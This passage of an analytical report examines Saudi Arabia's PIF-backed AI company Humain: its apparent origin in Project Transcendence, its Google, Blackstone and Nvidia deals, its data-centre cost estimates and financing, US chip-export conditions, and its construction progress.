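Martin also reported that PIF had dismissed Midha earlier in 2026 as part of the wider spending review. Alat reassigned its semiconductor team, and the review led to some layoffs. The company was moving resources meant for chips to the kingdom's newer plan to become a global data centre hub, while keeping its other manufacturing projects. The Iran war could not have caused these changes because they happened before it. Midha did not respond to Martin's request for comment.

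His replacement, Muhammad Nasser Aldawood, runs the industrials and mining section of PIF's regional investment division. He also chairs a cement company and a drilling company, according to People Matters' *Alat appoints Dr. Muhammad Nasser Aldawood as Acting CEO amid leadership reshuffle*, which presents the appointment as part of an effort to put Saudis in charge of national projects. Appointing someone from PIF would also give the fund closer control of Alat's spending. Aldawood was still acting chief executive at the end of August.

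Alat confirmed his appointment but told Martin that its "operations, partnerships, and strategic direction remain firmly in place." That fits the Lenovo and TK Elevator projects, which both moved forward in the following months. It is harder to accept for the company's overall direction, because semiconductors came first in Alat's list of business units and the statement, as Martin quoted it, did not mention chips.

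## Project Transcendence and how it led to Humain

Nine months after PIF launched Alat, Bloomberg reported on Project Transcendence, a plan for a similar entity for AI. Nair and colleagues cited people who spoke anonymously because the plans were not yet public, and the Saudi government did not immediately respond to the reporters. Like Alat, the new entity would partner with large foreign companies and offer them capital and help with infrastructure. It would also invest in data centres and startups, recruit people to the kingdom and encourage technology companies to put resources there.

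The sources expected the investment to "ultimately" reach $50 billion to $100 billion, but gave no date. They did not say how much PIF would supply, and one of them thought several government bodies might eventually take part. Saudi officials wanted this national champion to match G42, but Bloomberg did not specify whether in staff, revenue or computing power. Rivalry may also have influenced the $100 billion figure. A few months earlier, according to MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024), Abu Dhabi's MGX had joined BlackRock and Microsoft in a partnership to raise up to $100 billion for AI infrastructure.

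Rumours of a $100 billion AI group had circulated at an investment conference in Riyadh the week before Bloomberg's report, according to Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group*. The rumours and the report may have started with the same few officials, so they can't be treated as independent evidence. The newsletter understood the project to be separate from the proposed $40 billion fund, and noted that PIF prefers to settle a new company's details before announcing it. Several months of silence therefore did not mean that PIF had dropped the idea.

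### The Google partnership

Bloomberg's sources thought Transcendence might start from an AI hub that PIF was building with Google. One of them said the two partners planned to invest $5 billion to $10 billion. Google Cloud (2024) and PIF had announced the hub on 30 October, about a week before the Bloomberg report. It would be near Dammam, in the Eastern Province, where Google already had a cloud region. The hub would use Google's own AI chips as well as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI systems, and the partners would do joint research on Arabic language models.

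The partnership still needed regulatory approval, and neither company said how much it would invest. The only large figure in the announcement was a Google-commissioned forecast that the hub could add $71 billion to Saudi GDP over eight years.

Google Cloud (2025) announced the investment figure on 13 May 2025, the day after Humain's launch. It and PIF would jointly fund the hub with $10 billion and launch it with Humain. The amount matched the top of the range Bloomberg's source had given, which is good evidence that the source knew about the Google talks, but not that the much larger Transcendence figure was accurate. Google did not say how the partners would split the cost. Its forecasts, published the week President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, were now mostly about the United States and included 11,000 American jobs.

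### Is Humain the same project?

In its press release of 12 May 2025, *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse*, PIF called Humain a "unified operating company" that would both run AI businesses and invest in them. FTI Consulting, which represents PIF in the United States, sent the release out with a note about Trump's visit.

| | Transcendence, as Bloomberg's sources described it | Humain, as PIF launched it |
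|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Data centres, startups, talent | Data centres, cloud computing, AI models and products, investment |
| Chairman | Not given; the crown prince chairs Alat, its model | The crown prince |
| Structure | State entity like Alat, perhaps with several government bodies | Operating company owned by PIF |
| Partners | Large technology companies, perhaps starting with Google | None named at launch; Google a day later |
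| Money | $50 billion to $100 billion in the end | No figure |

Most of these similarities are weak evidence. The crown prince chairs several of PIF's companies, and almost any AI company that PIF founded would build data centres and look for foreign partners. The Google hub is stronger evidence, because it is a specific project that appears in both accounts, but PIF could have given it to Humain simply because Humain was its new AI company.

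Some journalists covering the launch described Humain as having grown out of Transcendence, but no Saudi official appears to have confirmed this or used the name Transcendence in public. Humain is very probably the company Bloomberg's sources had in mind, since it launched six months after Bloomberg's report, its plans included the Google hub, and no rival national champion has appeared. However, PIF has never linked the $100 billion reported for Transcendence to Humain.

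### What went into it

PIF said in its launch release that Humain would "streamline various data center initiatives", but did not list them. Accounts of Humain's origins usually include the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), an earlier PIF company. PIF did not name SCAI in the release, and there are no public terms for a transfer.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency, first developed the Arabic language model ALLaM, which Humain now offers as its own. Amin, Humain's chief executive, told Martin (2026), in *The ‘Switzerland’ of AI*, that shortages of GPUs and expert researchers were obstacles to building a model that could compete with the best. His team had used about 4,000 GPUs on ALLaM, he said, whereas OpenAI has hundreds of thousands. Humain is working with the American company Reflection AI to improve ALLaM. It also plans to sell access to other developers'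 open models, which anyone can download and run.

Aramco's contribution came last, when it bought its 49% stake. Amin had run Aramco's technology arm before Humain. PIF's deputy governor, Yazeed Al-Humied, said the deal brought the two owners' AI investments together, according to the press release that Abdel Azim reproduced. Aramco paid $2.6 billion in cash and added AI and computing assets, which neither owner itemised or valued. The cash alone would have valued Humain at about $5.4 billion, hardly more than its SpaceX shares were worth in June. Either the other assets are worth a lot, or Aramco got a very good price from another state-controlled company.

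### What the data centres would cost

Soon after the launch, Amin told the Financial Times that Humain would build 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centres by 2030 and 6.6 GW by 2034, for about $77 billion at current market rates, according to a summary by the business newsletter EnterpriseAM. That comes to about $11.7 billion per gigawatt. PIF and Aramco now target 3 GW by 2030, which would cost about $35 billion at the same rate. In September 2026 Amin gave Martin an industry average of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, or $33 billion to $36 billion for 3 GW.

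These figures probably leave out the chips. Amin was describing the cost of building a data centre, and he added that the big cloud companies buy their own GPUs when Humain builds for them. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the construction contract at $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt, which fits this reading. Chips seem to cost at least as much again. Humain has arranged a loan of up to $293 million for GPUs that will use about 25 megawatts, according to Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). That is about $11.7 million per megawatt, and the loan may not cover the full price.

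A data centre that Humain equips itself would therefore cost at least twice the headline rate. If Humain equipped all 3 GW, the total cost would be around $70 billion. The actual figure depends on how many customers bring their own chips, which Humain has not published.

It is also unclear whether the 3 GW and the older 1.9 GW measure the same thing. In the same week that Amin told Martin about the 3 GW, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) still reported 1.9 GW of "AI computing capacity" as Humain's goal for 2030. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN & AMD target 6GW of AI compute by 2034* had earlier attributed the 1.9 GW to Humain's joint venture with the American chipmaker AMD, a venture that began with a target of 500 megawatts.

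The 1.9 GW figure might cover only the power that reaches the computers, and the 3 GW figure all the power the sites draw, including cooling. But cooling and other overheads would then add 58%, which is a lot for a new data centre, even in Riyadh. The 3 GW might instead include sites that Humain builds for other companies' computers. Without a definition from Humain, it is unclear whether its plans for 2030 have grown. If 1.9 GW is the right number, the cost before chips would be about $22 billion.

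### Where the money is coming from

| Source | Sum | Terms | State in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | About $2.6 billion | Cash paid into Humain during 2026 | Deal closed |
| Blackstone | About $3 billion | Initial investment in a data centre partnership | Announced; amount spent not public |
| National Infrastructure Fund | Up to $667 million | Two loans | Signed in November |
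| Proposed data centre fund | $2.5 billion | Money from Saudi and foreign investors | No report that Humain has raised it |
| Loans against customers' contracts | Not published | Borrowing | Under way, according to Amin |
| PIF | Not published | Capital from the majority owner | Not public |

The Aramco, Blackstone and National Infrastructure Fund money adds up to about $6.3 billion, or 18% of the $35 billion. The proposed fund, which Hancock cited from Bloomberg, would raise the share to 25%. PIF has not disclosed its own contribution, which could raise the share substantially. Some of the $6.3 billion may not go into data centres, since Humain can use Aramco's cash for other things.

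Only Blackstone's share clearly comes from outside the Saudi state, and its size is uncertain. Amin says the American investment firm has committed $3 billion. But when the partners announced the deal, Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) described the $3 billion as the initial investment in a joint effort between Humain and AirTrunk, a data centre company that Blackstone owns with a Canadian pension fund. Humain may therefore be paying part of the $3 billion.

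In January 2026 the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, announced a non-binding framework for lending Humain up to $1.2 billion towards 250 megawatts of data centres (Infra, 2026). The November loans are the first under that framework, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). Infra's chairman is the economy minister, who also sits on PIF's board.

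The larger loan, at up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and grid connections that could serve 1 GW of computers. Nexithon Technologies reads this as a bet that electricity connections will soon be scarcer than chips. Amin had told Martin in September that he was not worried about grid capacity. Both could be right if the kingdom has plenty of power but still has to run lines to Humain's sites. At about $0.4 million per megawatt, the connections are a small part of the total cost.

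Amin wants shareholders to provide 30% of Humain's financing and outsiders 70%, and says he is getting close. On a $35 billion programme, PIF and Aramco would provide $10.5 billion and outsiders $24.5 billion. Much of the outside money would have to be debt, which Humain is raising against offtake agreements, contracts in which customers agree to buy computing capacity before Humain has built it. Banks can lend against the customers' future payments, so they value a contract with one of the world's largest technology companies more than a promise from a young Saudi company. Amin told Martin that "all of these offtakes are bankable."

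This arrangement also limits how fast Humain can build. Amin says lenders first ask who the customer is, so he tries to match the pace of construction to signed contracts. Delays are still a risk after a contract is signed, because customers normally don't pay until the computers are running.

The other source of outside money would be a share listing. Amin said in October 2025 that he aimed to list Humain in Riyadh and New York by 2029, and he has begun hiring people to prepare for it. Martin (2026), in *HUMAIN prepares to go public*, linked the plan to pressure from PIF on its companies to need less state money. Kurt Davis Jr of the advisory firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that a listing would lower Humain's borrowing costs by giving lenders audited accounts. He saw the timing as a problem because Humain would still have most of its spending ahead of it in 2029. Investors would be buying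 shares before anyone could check the profits from its construction programme.

### American chips and Chinese models

All of this depends on chips that Humain cannot buy without US approval. The United States controls exports of advanced AI chips, partly to keep them from China. In 2026 it moved the UAE into a more trusted category of countries, A:5, which lets G42 buy the chips without a licence until 2027. Hancock reported in September that Saudi Arabia did not have that status.

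The Saudi and American governments announced an AI partnership when the crown prince visited Washington in November 2025, but did not publish the details. Amin says it gives Humain access to all the chips it needs, and he sees no obstacles. In October 2026 Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, of up to 84 megawatts of computing capacity, including 50 megawatts for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Humain expects to use about 27,000 GPUs and to start installing them before the end of the year, EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reported.

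Under one public condition of the American deal, Humain will not let Chinese developers train frontier models, the most advanced ones, on its computers. It may still run finished Chinese models for its customers, a process called inference. Training a new model takes large numbers of chips, so the condition stops Chinese laboratories from using Humain to get computing power they cannot buy at home. It does not stop Chinese models from spreading, and Humain has already built an AI platform on one, MiniMax's M3. Amin says the American government accepts this, but his is the only public account, and the government could tighten the terms later.

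Mohammed Soliman of the consultancy McLarty Associates sees Humain's search for outside investors as partly a way to secure chips. Foreign shareholders, especially American ones, would bring it closer to an arrangement like G42's with Washington. If he is right, Humain has a reason to sell shares even when PIF can afford to fund it.

### The war

Attacks during the Iran war have hit AI infrastructure elsewhere in the Gulf, giving Humain's customers a new reason to hesitate. Amin told Martin that Humain was "hardening" its sites, had spread them across Saudi Arabia and was applying what Aramco had learned from protecting its oil facilities. He said demand had not dropped. The company told Bloomberg that its schedule had not changed.

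These assurances come from a company that is trying to sell computing and raise money, and the war has damaged Saudi petrochemical plants despite the kingdom's long experience of guarding them. Humain's largest project would also concentrate a lot of computing at one site. It is a 6 GW campus on 24 square kilometres at Al-Saad in Riyadh, according to MEED Projects' May 2026 project profile, *Humain*. Hardening each site adds to its cost, and Humain has not said by how much.

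### How much is running

Humain has not published how much capacity it has in operation. In August 2025 Amin said it had sold all the capacity in its existing data centres and in those under construction, according to Semafor's *PIF’s AI unit has already sold out its data center capacity*. These included a site it runs with the American chipmaker Groq. He did not give a total, so the amount sold could be very small.

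The original schedule was to open the first 50 megawatts by the end of 2025 and add 50 more each quarter, reaching 250 megawatts by the end of 2026. The visible projects are at an earlier stage. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that the two companies had begun work by September on the first 100 megawatts of a planned 1.5 GW campus at Oxagon. The 100-megawatt contract in Riyadh, also at Al-Saad, was still out to tender in October. The profile of the 6 GW campus there listed zero progress in May but a completion date of November 2029. That date is hard to believe because Humain's target for the whole country is 3 GW by 2030.

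Data centres in Saudi Arabia had a total capacity of 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 megawatts in 2021, according to official figures. Even if Humain owned all of them, it would need to add more than 600 megawatts a year from 2027 to 2030 to reach 3 gigawatts.
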